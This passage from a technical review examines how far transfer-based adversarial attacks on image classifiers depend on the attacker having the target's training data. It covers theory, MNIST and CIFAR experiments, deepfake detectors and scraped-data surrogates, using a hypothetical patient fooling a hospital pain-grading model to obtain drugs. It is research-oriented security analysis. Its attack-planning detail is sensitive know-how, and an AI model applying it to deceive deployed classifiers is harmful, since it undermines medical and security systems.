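Their explanation is that two networks can compute exactly the same function while one has its internal representation rotated relative to the other. Any attack on the input then transfers perfectly. For an attack on the representation, the share that transfers is again a cosine, this time between a vector and a randomly rotated copy of itself. With 512 internal dimensions, its size is typically about 0.035. Random initialisation can therefore greatly change a network's internal representation while barely changing its response to pixels. The test gave the attacks generous budgets, though, from 0.25 to 1.0. If those refer to pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, even the smallest is about four times the usual 16/255.

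Architecture is a bigger problem than the seed, as the weak transfer from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer in Wang and colleagues' tests suggests. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, use the same pairing, with one training set for both, to argue that surrogates and targets come from different distributions of models. They prove an upper limit on how badly an attack can do against the target. It is a sum of three parts:

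- how badly the attack does on the surrogates
- a penalty for sharpness, meaning that a slight shift would undo the attack
- a measure of how far the distribution of surrogates is from the distribution of targets

Training data mainly affects the last part, where its effect isn't separated from those of architecture and training method. An attacker can reduce the first two parts without knowing anything about the target's data. The limit is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show how much a given attacker would lose by having the wrong photographs.

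Two more assumptions fail in deep networks. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so the cosine at the clean picture is only a rough guide to where a ten-step attack ends up. A large network also often has more parameters than training examples, and then $\sigma^2 d/n$ is no longer the right formula for the error. The three effects of data should still occur in deep networks, but the numbers in the table won't apply.

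### Fragile features

The linear example assumed a common rule for both sides to find. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose an explanation of what this rule is in real pictures and why it is so easy to attack.

They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if some correlation is left after the worst change that the budget allows:

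$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A useful feature can still fail this test even with γ set to zero. Such a feature predicts the label on ordinary pictures, but a change too small to see can make it predict the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues call these features non-robust. Ordinary training aims only at accuracy, so a network will use them as readily as it uses features such as ears or tails.

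To show that non-robust features exist, they built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a wrong class for each picture, altered the picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and recorded the wrong class as its label. A person might see a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing among the ten classes.

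A harder version of the experiment always paired the same true class with the same wrong one, so that learning what dogs look like would mislead a network in the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the easier version and 64.4% in the harder one. The invisible alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

Non-robust features belong to the data distribution, so classifiers trained on independent samples from it will probably learn similar ones, and an attack that exploits them in one classifier will work on the other. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the harder version of their altered data. Ordinary attacks transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from this data. This is consistent with their explanation, although five architectures are a small sample.

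An attacker with fresh data from the same source should do nearly as well as one who stole the target's training data, because the fragile features that matter appear in every sample from that source. In the linear example, these features belong to the 1 in the numerator, not to $\rho v$.

This account gives an attacker with data from elsewhere less reason to expect the attack to transfer. People everywhere furrow their brows in pain, but a faint pattern that predicts pain scores at the hospital might depend on its cameras or lighting. Ilyas and colleagues use a simple case to show how a classifier can come to rely on such a pattern. The two classes are Gaussian, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a common covariance $\Sigma$, and the best classifier gives the features the weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. A feature that barely differs between the classes still gets a large weight if it varies very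 little within each class.

In an invented example, feature 1 at the hospital has a mean of ±1 and a variance of 1, and feature 2 has a mean of ±0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The best weights are 1 and 10. The clinic abroad has the same means, but its noisier cameras give feature 2 a variance of 1, so its best weights are 1 and 0.1. The clinic's classifier correctly classifies about 84% of the hospital's patients, compared with 92% for the hospital's own classifier, but the cosine between the two sets of weights is only 0.20. A surrogate can therefore classify the hospital's patients fairly well and still be a poor guide to attacking the hospital's model, and an attacker who judges the surrogate by its accuracy won't notice.

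Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that the account doesn't cover every adversarial example. They cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and treats them as flaws specific to one set of weights. If an attack relies on a bug in the surrogate, even the target's exact training set may not help, since a second training run would produce different weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions the account. It tests whether a network can learn good general-purpose representations from non-robust features alone, as it should if those features were as useful as natural ones.

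### Shared directions, and a counterexample

An attack can succeed even when the cosine between its direction and the target's gradient is well below 1. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many mutually perpendicular directions would fool a model. Suppose that a change fools the model if it achieves at least a fraction α of the steepest possible rise in loss. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most $1/\alpha^2$ of these directions can fool the model (and never more than there are input dimensions). If a fifth of the steepest rise is enough, an attack with a cosine of 0.2 fools the model, and there can be up to 25 such perpendicular directions.

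With two simple networks trained on handwritten digits, an average of 44.28 directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two convolutional networks, a type better suited to images, shared far fewer directions. The surrogate had 15.18 and only 2.24 transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

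They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries. In the direction of an attack, the surrogate network's boundary was 1.64 from a typical image, and a second network's boundary was on average only 0.32 from the surrogate's. The attacks had a length of 5, so they overshot both boundaries by a wide margin. Attacks this long can transfer even when the boundaries are poorly aligned, which can hide much of the harm that worse data would do to the attack.

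All of these models learned from the same public collection, so the counts don't measure how many directions an attacker with other data would have left. But one of the paper's attacks hardly needs training data. It shifts a picture along the difference between the average pictures of two classes. On 3s and 7s, this cut a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a plain neural network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. Tramèr and colleagues prove that the shift will fool a model with some probability if the model's internal features roughly preserve this direction and its final weights line up with it. An outsider could estimate these averages from a fairly small fresh sample, as long as it came from a source with similar averages.

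They also built a case in which sharing the data doesn't help. Using 3s and 7s again, they trained a linear model and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pixel values. Attacks transferred between the two more than 60% of the time. Then they changed two pixels at the centre of every image, giving them opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. The product of the two pixels now identified the digit perfectly, but only the quadratic model could use it. After both models were retrained on the same altered images, small changes still fooled each of them, but the changes that fooled one had no effect on the other.

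The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. Still, it shows that two accurate but fragile models can be trained on the same data without sharing their weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues also describe a thought experiment in which two models use separate parts of the input, as if one pain classifier used only the eyes and another only the mouth. An attack made for one would fail on the other, but an attack made on a surrogate that had learned from the whole face should still work on both.

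### How the data could shape a network's weak points

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) proposes an internal mechanism, missing from the older accounts, that makes two networks weak in the same directions. Networks represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions, an arrangement known as superposition, so the directions that stand for different concepts can't all be at right angles. Strengthening one concept therefore slightly strengthens or weakens others. An attacker can combine many of these side effects until the network outputs the wrong class.

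In a toy model, a matrix $W_e$ compresses the input and a vector $w_c$ measures the evidence for each class $c$. The best small change to the input for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is proportional to $W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$. Projected gradient descent, which does not use this formula, found changes whose cosine similarity to this best change was between 0.92 and 0.97.

Training data matters because correlations between inputs constrain how a network packs its concepts. Networks trained on similar data therefore tend to have similar packings, with similar side effects that an attacker can exploit. In the synthetic tests, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the two models' packings converged. On this account, an attacker needs data with the same correlations as the target's data, and having the same individual records matters much less. If several packings suit the data equally well, the random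 seed could determine which one a network learns, so an attack might not transfer even if the attacker has the exact training set.

Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, and as an addition to the account by Ilyas and colleagues. The 98% figure comes from their synthetic setting, so it is not an estimate for a deployed classifier. They also tested vision transformers on ordinary images, mostly with an artificially narrow layer to force concepts together, and found attacks with the structure they expected. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and reinterprets the mislabelled-picture experiment. It argues that the altered pictures taught the new network something useful because the alterations were interfering mixtures of useful features.

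None of this theory guarantees that a particular attack will work. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) does prove such a guarantee, for an attacker who can query the target repeatedly. The attacker starts with 10,000 pictures that were not in the training set, picks the 299 closest to the picture under attack, and asks the target to label them. The attacker then trains a surrogate on those labels and attacks it. If the result doesn't fool the target, the attacker adds the failed attempt and the target's answer to the surrogate's training data, shrinks the search region, and trains again. As long as the surrogate can match the target's answers with some confidence, the attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds.

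The guarantee doesn't require any of the target's training data, but it depends on the target's answers at every round, and the hospital's attacker never sees those answers.

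## Experiments that vary how much data attacker and target share

To measure how much the target's own training examples help an attacker, researchers draw the attacker's and the target's data from one dataset. The two sets then have the same source and labels, and the researchers choose how many examples the sets share.

### Two halves of MNIST

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues ran this experiment in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial example". They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in half. They trained a small network and a larger one on the first half, and a second small network on the other half. Each network misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images.

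For each network, the researchers looked for the smallest change to each test image that would fool it, then tested the altered images on the other two networks. They repeated the test with the changes enlarged to about 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or roughly 25 grey levels out of 255.

| Surrogate | Target | Training images | Errors, smallest change | Errors, enlarged change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
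| Larger network | Small network | Same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| Larger network | Small network | Different halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| Small network | Larger network | Same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| Small network | Larger network | Different halves | 8.2% | 50% |

The first two rows use the same surrogate, and the last two use the same target. Within each pair of rows, only the training images and the randomness of training differ. Random noise of the enlarged size caused errors on less than 3% of images.

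A shared training set made the attack two to four times as successful with the enlarged change. With the smallest change, the larger network's attack hardly transferred, so there was little transfer for shared data to increase. The enlarged change is closer to a real transfer attack, because an attacker who can't see the target has good reason to use more than the minimum change.

The two small networks had the same architecture but different training images. With the enlarged change, images altered to fool one network also fooled the other 27% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other. In this test, sharing the target's training data helped an attacker more than sharing its architecture.

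This evidence is limited because it comes from only three networks, each trained once. The networks also made no errors on the half of the images they were trained on, but misclassified 2.3% to 2.5% of the other half. A network that fits its training set this closely has probably learned many of that set's chance features, which favours a surrogate trained on the same images. The surrogate's advantage might be smaller against a network that stopped training earlier.

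### How few examples an attacker needs

In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave the attacker none of the target's training examples. Their targets classified PDF files as harmless or malicious by counting keywords in each file's structure. They trained each target on 500 files and gave the attacker 100 others from the same collection.

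The attacker knew which keywords the target counted and what type of classifier it was. The attacker could add keywords to a malicious file but not remove any, since removing content tends to corrupt a PDF. They labelled their 100 files by querying the target, but using the true labels instead gave similar results because the target was almost always right.

One of the targets was a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with a flat boundary. An attacker who knew everything about it could almost always hide a malicious file by adding 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker with only the 100 files succeeded slightly less often. This attacker lacked the target's parameters and training examples and had only a fifth as much data, so none of these differences can have mattered much here.

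The task was easy for an attacker, though, because a single keyword common in harmless PDFs had the largest weight in most runs. The best attack was to keep adding that keyword up to the limit. Even a small sample would reveal such a strong signal. The hospital's pain classifier probably doesn't depend so heavily on any single pixel.

In a test on handwritten 8s and 9s, Demontis and colleagues trained surrogates on either 5,900 or 1,180 images, none of which were in the target's training set. They repeated the test ten times, using support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and small neural networks as surrogates, each in a simple and a more complex version.

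Demontis and colleagues found that simple surrogates did better on average, as their theory predicts, and did about as well with 1,180 images as with 5,900. They conclude that an attacker with a small amount of similar data needs no queries and almost no knowledge of the model.

They got similar results with Android malware, training on 30,000 apps and letting the attacker add up to 30 features to each malicious one. As in the PDF test, the attacker knew the features. The surrogate and the target also both used labels from the antivirus service VirusTotal, so the attacker didn't have to guess how the target's developer had decided which apps were malicious.

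Both tests by Demontis and colleagues had only two classes, and the surrogates were small by current standards. The results suggest that about a thousand fresh photographs could be enough to attack a classifier that only separates pain from no pain. A deep network with eleven grades of pain would have many more boundaries for the surrogate to get right, and these tests don't show how many photographs that would take.

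### Overlap in pictures and in classes

Richards and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and varied the overlap in classes as well as in training pictures. Each model learned half of a dataset's classes from half of its training data, so the amount of data and the number of classes stayed constant while the overlap changed. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the surrogate and the target had 50 classes each.

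Richards and colleagues tested data overlaps of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% at each of five levels of class overlap, which gave 25 combinations for CIFAR-100. They ran each combination five times and averaged the results. Each run used a new surrogate, a new target and a new random choice of shared classes and images. Training the 250 networks for this dataset took 312.5 hours on a single graphics processor.

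The data percentages apply only within the shared classes. For example, two models that share 2 of their 50 classes, and every picture in those two, count as sharing 100% of the data, although only about 4% of their training pictures are the same. The percentages are therefore not directly comparable with figures for overlap across the whole training set.

Richards and colleagues used projected gradient descent with up to 1,000 steps as the attack. They measured success as the drop in accuracy on test pictures from the shared classes only, then calculated its correlation with each type of overlap. A correlation of 1 means that success rises in a straight line with overlap, and a negative correlation means that success tends to fall as overlap rises.

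| Dataset | Classes in full dataset | Passes through the training data | Correlation with shared data | Correlation with shared classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 200 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

Richards and colleagues expected all eight correlations to be positive, but two were negative. On CIFAR-10, attacks did better when the models shared no pictures than when they shared all of them. On CIFAR-100, attacks did better when the models shared fewer classes. Even on Mini-ImageNet, where both correlations were positive, success did not rise steadily with sharing. It reached 35 points when the models shared half of the classes and three quarters of the data, higher than in any neighbouring combination.

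The table has a fairly clear pattern, although Richards and colleagues stress how irregular the results are. The attacker gained from shared data on the datasets with 100 classes (CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet), and from shared classes on those with ten. The square of a correlation gives the proportion of the variation that a straight line accounts for. By this measure, shared data accounts for 66% of the variation on CIFAR-100 and 68% on Mini-ImageNet, but only 10% on Fashion-MNIST and 19% on CIFAR-10, where the relationship is the reverse of the expected one. Shared classes account for 67% on Fashion-MNIST and 43% on CIFAR-10, but less than 10% on the other two.

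Richards and colleagues say they don't know the cause. One possible cause is the number of pictures per class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures in each class and CIFAR-100 has 500, and the linear prediction is that shared examples help most when examples are scarce. Another is the length of training. The networks went through the data 200 times on the two larger datasets and 10 or 20 times on the smaller ones, so the networks that trained longer had more opportunity to memorise individual pictures. This would also fit the MNIST result, since those networks trained until they made no errors on their own half. The experiment can't separate these explanations because its four datasets differ in several ways at once.

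A correlation also doesn't give the size of an effect. If the drop in accuracy rose evenly from 30 points to 32 as the models shared more data, the correlation would be perfect, but two extra points would hardly justify stealing a dataset. Richards and colleagues describe the loss from having less shared data as "non-trivial", so the effect was probably larger than in this example.

### An attacker with one attempt

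On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the five runs of a combination differed most when the models shared few classes. This is probably partly because the classes were chosen at random. Two shared classes might be two breeds of dog, which are easy to confuse, or a dog and a lorry. CIFAR-100 also has only 100 test pictures per class, so with two shared classes the result depends on 200 pictures.

An attack can also fail to transfer because the surrogate and target were trained on different classes. Projected gradient descent tends to push an image towards whichever wrong class is closest in the surrogate. If the surrogate was trained to distinguish two breeds of dog, an easy attack is to make it misclassify one as the other. A target that wasn't trained on the second breed can't predict it, so the same change may have little effect.

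The variation between runs matters because the attacker in this experiment gets one attempt and needs a certain minimum success rate. In a made-up example, accuracy falls by 35 points on average when the models share all their classes, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. When they share only a few, the average drop is 38 points, but the standard deviation is 10. An attacker who plans for a result two standard deviations below average can count on a drop of 29 points in the first case and only 18 in the second, even though the second has the higher average. An attacker who doesn't know the target's label set also can't tell which case they are in.

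Richards and colleagues therefore developed a masked version of projected gradient descent. At each step, the attack:

1. multiplies the surrogate's class scores by a random mask, which hides some of the classes
2. calculates an ordinary update from the scores that are left, and keeps it within the budget
3. repeats this with other masks, 100 in all, and averages the resulting changes.

A change that only turns one breed of dog into the other is useless whenever the mask hides the second breed. The average therefore favours changes that would work with many label sets, including ones the attacker hasn't thought of. With 250 steps and 100 masks, each picture needs 25,000 gradient calculations. (Richards and colleagues give 250,000, which seems to be an error.) The masked experiments took about 3,700 hours of computing.

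The masked attack's success hardly depended on how many classes the models shared, and it rose smoothly with the amount of shared data. An attacker can therefore test the attack on two of their own models that share few classes and no images, and treat the result as a lower bound on the success to expect against the real target. This takes at most a twentieth of the work of testing every combination.

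It is a lower bound only when both models have the same architecture and are trained on data from the same source, as in the experiment. An attacker who divides their own photographs between two models will always meet the second condition in the trial, but the hospital's photographs may come from a different source. The trial would then overestimate the attack's success against the hospital's model.

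Richards and colleagues also make a weaker claim about how much results vary between repeated runs. They describe this variation as low when the models share all classes, which was already true of the standard attack. The masked attack helps an attacker who doesn't know the label set, but a single attempt may still do badly by chance.

An estimate for a large batch of pictures is also of limited use to a patient with one photograph, although a gang with hundreds of patients could plan around the average. According to *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), Katzir and Elovici showed in 2021 that an attacker can hardly ever reliably predict whether a particular adversarial example will fool an unseen target.

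### Reasons for caution

Richards and colleagues used a very large perturbation budget in this experiment, setting ε to 0.3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about 76 grey levels, nearly ten times the 8/255 common on CIFAR-10, and a person would easily notice such changes. On CIFAR-10, changes this large may fool the target almost regardless of the surrogate's training data, in which case the correlation would mostly reflect chance.

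The results also lack a comparison with random noise of the same size, which the MNIST experiment included. Noise this strong would probably cause some errors by itself, and those errors would count towards the accuracy drop even though they don't depend on the surrogate.

The surrogate and the target always had the same architecture. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of data, but it leaves open whether shared data helps as much when the attacker guesses the architecture wrong. The MNIST results suggest it can, since adversarial examples transferred well between the larger and the small network when both were trained on the same half of the data.

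Richards and colleagues checked their results on the full ImageNet collection, but ran each combination only once because of the computing time required. They estimate that the full experiment with five runs would take about 40,000 hours, or four and a half years, on one processor. Their check covered 2, 50 and 100 shared classes, at most a tenth of ImageNet's 1,000. Single runs are least reliable at such low overlap, where results on the smaller datasets varied most.

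They also compared the standard attack with a momentum version, which is meant to transfer better, and found only small gains in some cases. Momentum made a large difference in the ten-step tests by Wang and colleagues. Richards and colleagues suggest that such refinements help mainly when an attack takes few steps and stop mattering after 250 or more.

Another of their results has a second possible explanation. They hardened both models with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data so that a model learns to classify them correctly. On Mini-ImageNet, the hardened targets were up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack than ordinary ones. The gap was widest when the models shared few classes and had almost no correlation with the amount of shared data (0.01). Measuring only the drop in accuracy can hide this problem, because a hardened model usually starts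 with lower accuracy on clean pictures and so has less accuracy to lose.

Richards and colleagues think that hardening overfitted the targets to attacks on their own classes. But they also hardened the surrogates, which may have made the attacks stronger. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), attacks made on hardened surrogates transferred better to both ordinary and hardened targets, averaged over 32 pairs of models for each combination of surrogate and target type. Separating the two explanations would require hardening only the surrogates or only the targets while varying the overlap.

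### Newer networks

Nobody seems to have published a version of this experiment with current architectures. The closest recent work is on deepfake detectors, which are models trained to distinguish manipulated pictures of faces from genuine ones. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one kind of fake (swapped faces, re-enacted expressions, wholly synthetic faces or edited faces), and the fifth contained all four.

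They altered 2,000 fakes to make a surrogate classify them as genuine, with ε set to 8/255, and then tested them on every other detector. They used two attacks, AutoAttack, which is a standard battery of methods, and CW-EOT, which looks for a change that fools the surrogate by a clear margin even after small rotations, shifts and added noise. They then compared pairs of detectors that differed in only one measured respect.

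| What surrogate and target share | Gain with AutoAttack (points) | Gain with CW-EOT (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family of architecture | 3.73 | 7.12 |

Sharing the training data increased the share of fakes that passed as genuine, among those the target had originally caught. The increase was six times as large with CW-EOT (95% confidence interval 14.60 to 23.46 points) as with AutoAttack (1.68 to 4.70 points). Two experiments on shared data could therefore disagree simply because they used different attacks, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from a correlation based on projected gradient descent alone.

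If results from deepfake detectors also apply to the hospital's model, an attacker who downloads the same public pretrained network that the hospital's developer started from could gain as much as one who steals the training photographs.

These results don't show how much it helps an attacker to have the target's exact examples, because detectors with different training data had also learned from different kinds of fake. A surrogate trained on fresh examples of the same kind might have done almost as well as one trained on the target's own, but the test didn't include such a surrogate. Overlap also didn't guarantee transfer. In CW-EOT attacks between detectors trained on all four kinds of fake and detectors trained on only one, the success rate was 24% to 34% for three of the kinds but only 13% to 14% for edited faces, even though the full training set included them too. Mamede and colleagues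 trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

On average, a surrogate fooled the target on 7.21% of fakes with AutoAttack and 19.52% with CW-EOT. Mamede and colleagues also counted how many fakes would get through if the attacker could choose the best altered version of each one. Even when they excluded surrogates with the target's architecture or its complete set of fakes, 64.48% would get through. By their rules, the attacker would be choosing among 60 to 80 altered versions of each picture. An attacker would need feedback from the target to choose that well, and the hospital's attacker gets none.

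### Amount and identity

An attacker can have too little data or the wrong examples. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) proposed a framework for describing such limits, named FAIL for features, algorithms, instances and leverage. Instances are the labelled training examples the attacker has, and leverage is the set of features the attacker can change. Researchers who use the framework must state what they assume about each of the four, so they can't leave out the attacker's data by accident.

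Under "instances", Suciu and colleagues ask whether the attacker knows the whole training set, knows part of it, or has enough examples to train a good classifier. A tool that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit may learn from public records that anyone can copy, while a malware detector may rely on private or scarce samples. Suciu and colleagues warn that a surrogate trained on incomplete data can have gaps that the target doesn't have. An attack that exploits such a gap works on the surrogate but fails on the target, so the attacker overestimates their chances.

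The study's main experiments concern poisoning, in which the attacker plants examples in the target's training data. The study also tested one earlier evasion attack and found it less effective when the attacker's knowledge was limited. According to Richards and colleagues, the study gave the attacker either 70% or 100% of the training set. An attacker with 70% has fewer examples than the target, but all of them come from the target's training set. Richards and colleagues instead replaced some of the target's examples with fresh ones while keeping the number the same.

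| Experiment | Amount of the attacker's data | Which examples the attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| *Intriguing properties of neural networks* | Same as the target's | All of the target's, or none |
| Richards and colleagues | Same as the target's | From none to all of the target's within shared classes |
| Biggio and colleagues | A fifth of the target's | None of the target's |
| Demontis and colleagues | A fifth of the target's, or the same | None of the target's |
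| Suciu and colleagues | 70% of the target's, or the same | Only the target's |
| Mamede and colleagues | Not varied separately | The target's, or examples of another kind |

The MNIST experiment and the one by Richards and colleagues keep the amount of data fixed, so they can isolate the effect of which examples the attacker has. In the Richards experiment, this effect is cleanest where the models share all their classes. Demontis and colleagues can isolate the effect of the amount of data, because their surrogate is never trained on any of the target's examples. The PDF test changed both the amount of data and the examples, and also removed access to the target's parameters, so it can show only that the combined loss in attack effectiveness was small.

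None of these experiments separately varies how much data the attacker has and whether it is the target's own training data, while keeping the target the same. A test could give one attacker 1,000 of the target's training pictures, a second attacker 1,000 new pictures from the same source, and a third attacker 10,000 new ones. This would show whether the linear prediction that the third attacker does best also holds for deep networks.

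## Experiments with data from a different source or with different labels

An attacker who can't get the hospital's photographs has to collect others, probably of different patients and with different grades. The experiments in the previous section took the attacker's and the target's data from one collection, so they can't measure how much this reduces the attack's success. Jalwana and colleagues crawled the web for pictures of ImageNet's categories, trained surrogates on those pictures, and used the surrogates to attack public ImageNet classifiers.

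### Surrogates trained on scraped pictures

The surrogates had six different architectures and were trained on about 1,000 scraped pictures per class. The simplest surrogates had two classes, such as koalas and everything else, and others had 14 or 25 (listed as 24 in the results tables). The targets were a ResNet-50, a VGG-13 and a MobileNet-V2.

Jalwana and colleagues trained another network, a perturbation generator, to turn random noise into a pattern that, when added to pictures, makes the surrogates misclassify them. The pattern doesn't depend on the picture, so an attacker can add it to any number of photographs with almost no extra computation, which would suit a gang with hundreds of patients.

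Generators given new noise each time did better than those that were always given the same noise and so learned only one pattern. With two-class surrogates, the best of four generators cut the targets' accuracy by 20.5 points, and the others cut it by 10.7 to 14.3 points.

The table gives the average accuracy drop in points. The surrogates in the last column are public ImageNet networks, which share the targets' training data and labels.

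| Surrogates used together | Scraped, 2 classes | Scraped, 14 classes | Scraped, 24 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one network | 20.5 | – | – | – |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121 | 23.0 | – | – | – |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | – | 54.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | – | 61.0 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

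With the same architectures and 24 classes, an attacker without the target's data loses 3.9 points with the group of three networks, 10.4 with the group with two VGGs and 13.8 with the group with two ResNets. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is 51 points, but it also reflects the weakest attack's use of one surrogate instead of four.

The number of classes changed along with the data, and it matters a great deal. For the group of three, going from 2 classes to 24 added 20.3 points with no change of source. Surrogates trained on scraped pictures of all 1,000 classes might have closed the gap entirely, but Jalwana and colleagues, who had those pictures, had cleaned only 25 classes. The ImageNet surrogates also trained on far more pictures, about 1.3 million instead of roughly 24,000.

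In other ways, the experiment was easier than a real attack. Jalwana and colleagues searched for pictures using ImageNet's own class names. They trained the generators and measured transfer on six classes (trailer trucks, tanks, police vans, military uniforms, gorillas and koalas), all of which the targets also recognise. They say their data doesn't overlap with ImageNet's, but they don't describe checking for duplicates, and a new crawl could easily pick some up. A real attacker without the target's data could therefore lose less or more than 4 to 14 points.

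Some of the differences may also be due to chance. Jalwana and colleagues report no repeated runs, and one group of surrogates did 2.9 points better with 14 classes than with 24, against the general trend. They also give no perturbation budget for the generators.

They then did the reverse, using ImageNet networks to attack models trained on scraped pictures, and the results were even less regular. Against 24-class targets, the two groups of four surrogates caused drops of 59.3 and 58.3 points. The group of three caused a drop of only 27.3 points, compared with 43.9 against 14-class targets.

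Two-class targets lost about 31 points of accuracy on average, and Jalwana and colleagues conclude that models with fewer classes are more robust. Part of this apparent robustness is probably due to measuring an attack's success by the drop in accuracy. Their two-class models started at about 92%, and guessing still gets half of an evenly split set right, so reducing such a model to guessing lowers its accuracy by only 42 points. A 24-class model reduced to guessing loses nearly all its accuracy.

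Querying the target helped these attackers surprisingly little. Jalwana and colleagues let the attacker use the target to label pictures that blend one class into another, because such pictures tend to lie close to the target's decision boundary. With 10,000 blended pictures per class, the attack from two-class surrogates improved by 5.1%.

### The same task from two search engines

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* began when Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) wanted to test the models of large technology companies and realised they did not know what data to train a surrogate on. Their experiment varies the three factors that DUMB stands for: dataset source, model architecture and class balance (the share of training examples in each class).

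They collected pictures from Bing and Google for three tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. After removing duplicates and unsuitable pictures, they kept 10,000 per task from each search engine. They trained 72 models on these pictures, using three architectures and four class balances from 50/50 to 20/80. Using seven attacks, they tested each model as a surrogate against all 24 models for its task, including itself.

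Alecci and colleagues present the success rates mainly as charts, but they report that attacks did much better when the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, even if their pictures came from different search engines. When the architectures differed, most attacks almost failed. On pictures of men and women, the best attack succeeded nearly every time in four of the eight combinations of matched and mismatched conditions. These are presumably the four with a shared architecture, two of which have different data sources. If so, switching search engines barely reduced that attack's success rate.

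The task also made a large difference. Attacks transferred well on men and women, the task on which the models were least accurate, and poorly on bikes and motorbikes, which the models classified almost perfectly. Alecci and colleagues suggest that models are easier to fool when they are less accurate at their task. Three tasks are too few to establish this, but if it is true, the hospital's model would be easier to fool because grading pain from a face is hard.

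The experiment probably understates how much using a different data source weakens the attack. Google and Bing index much of the same web, and Alecci and colleagues removed duplicates within each dataset but don't mention checking for duplicates across them. They fine-tuned existing networks, so their surrogates and targets probably also shared ImageNet pretraining. They also allowed ε up to 0.3 if the image kept a modest structural similarity to the original, and changes that large can hide the effect of mismatched data.

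Alecci and colleagues conclude that the source matters, but their test can't show how much an attacker loses by using a different source from the target's. It compares attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction, and the attacker has the wrong source in both. The statistics are also odd, because the task for which they report a significant difference (p = 0.01) is cats and dogs, where they describe the two curves as almost overlapping.

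Their result on class balance is clearer. If one class is rare in the training data, an attack can easily make a picture of the rare class pass as the common one, but the reverse is very difficult. If severe pain is the rarer grade in the hospital's photographs, a patient who wants drugs would often be attempting the difficult kind of attack.

They also tried six simple alterations, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, which need no surrogate or data. On the task using pictures of men and women, a simple alteration did better than the calculated attack in 101 of 336 comparisons, mostly when the surrogate had the wrong architecture. The figures for the other two tasks were 79 and 81. The black square worked best, though anyone who looked at the picture would notice it.

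In the follow-up *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) ran more than 130,000 evaluations on three image tasks to test whether adversarial training is worthwhile against such attackers. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) report that the follow-up found significant gaps in the robustness of hardened models, and they apply the same scheme to five deepfake detectors.

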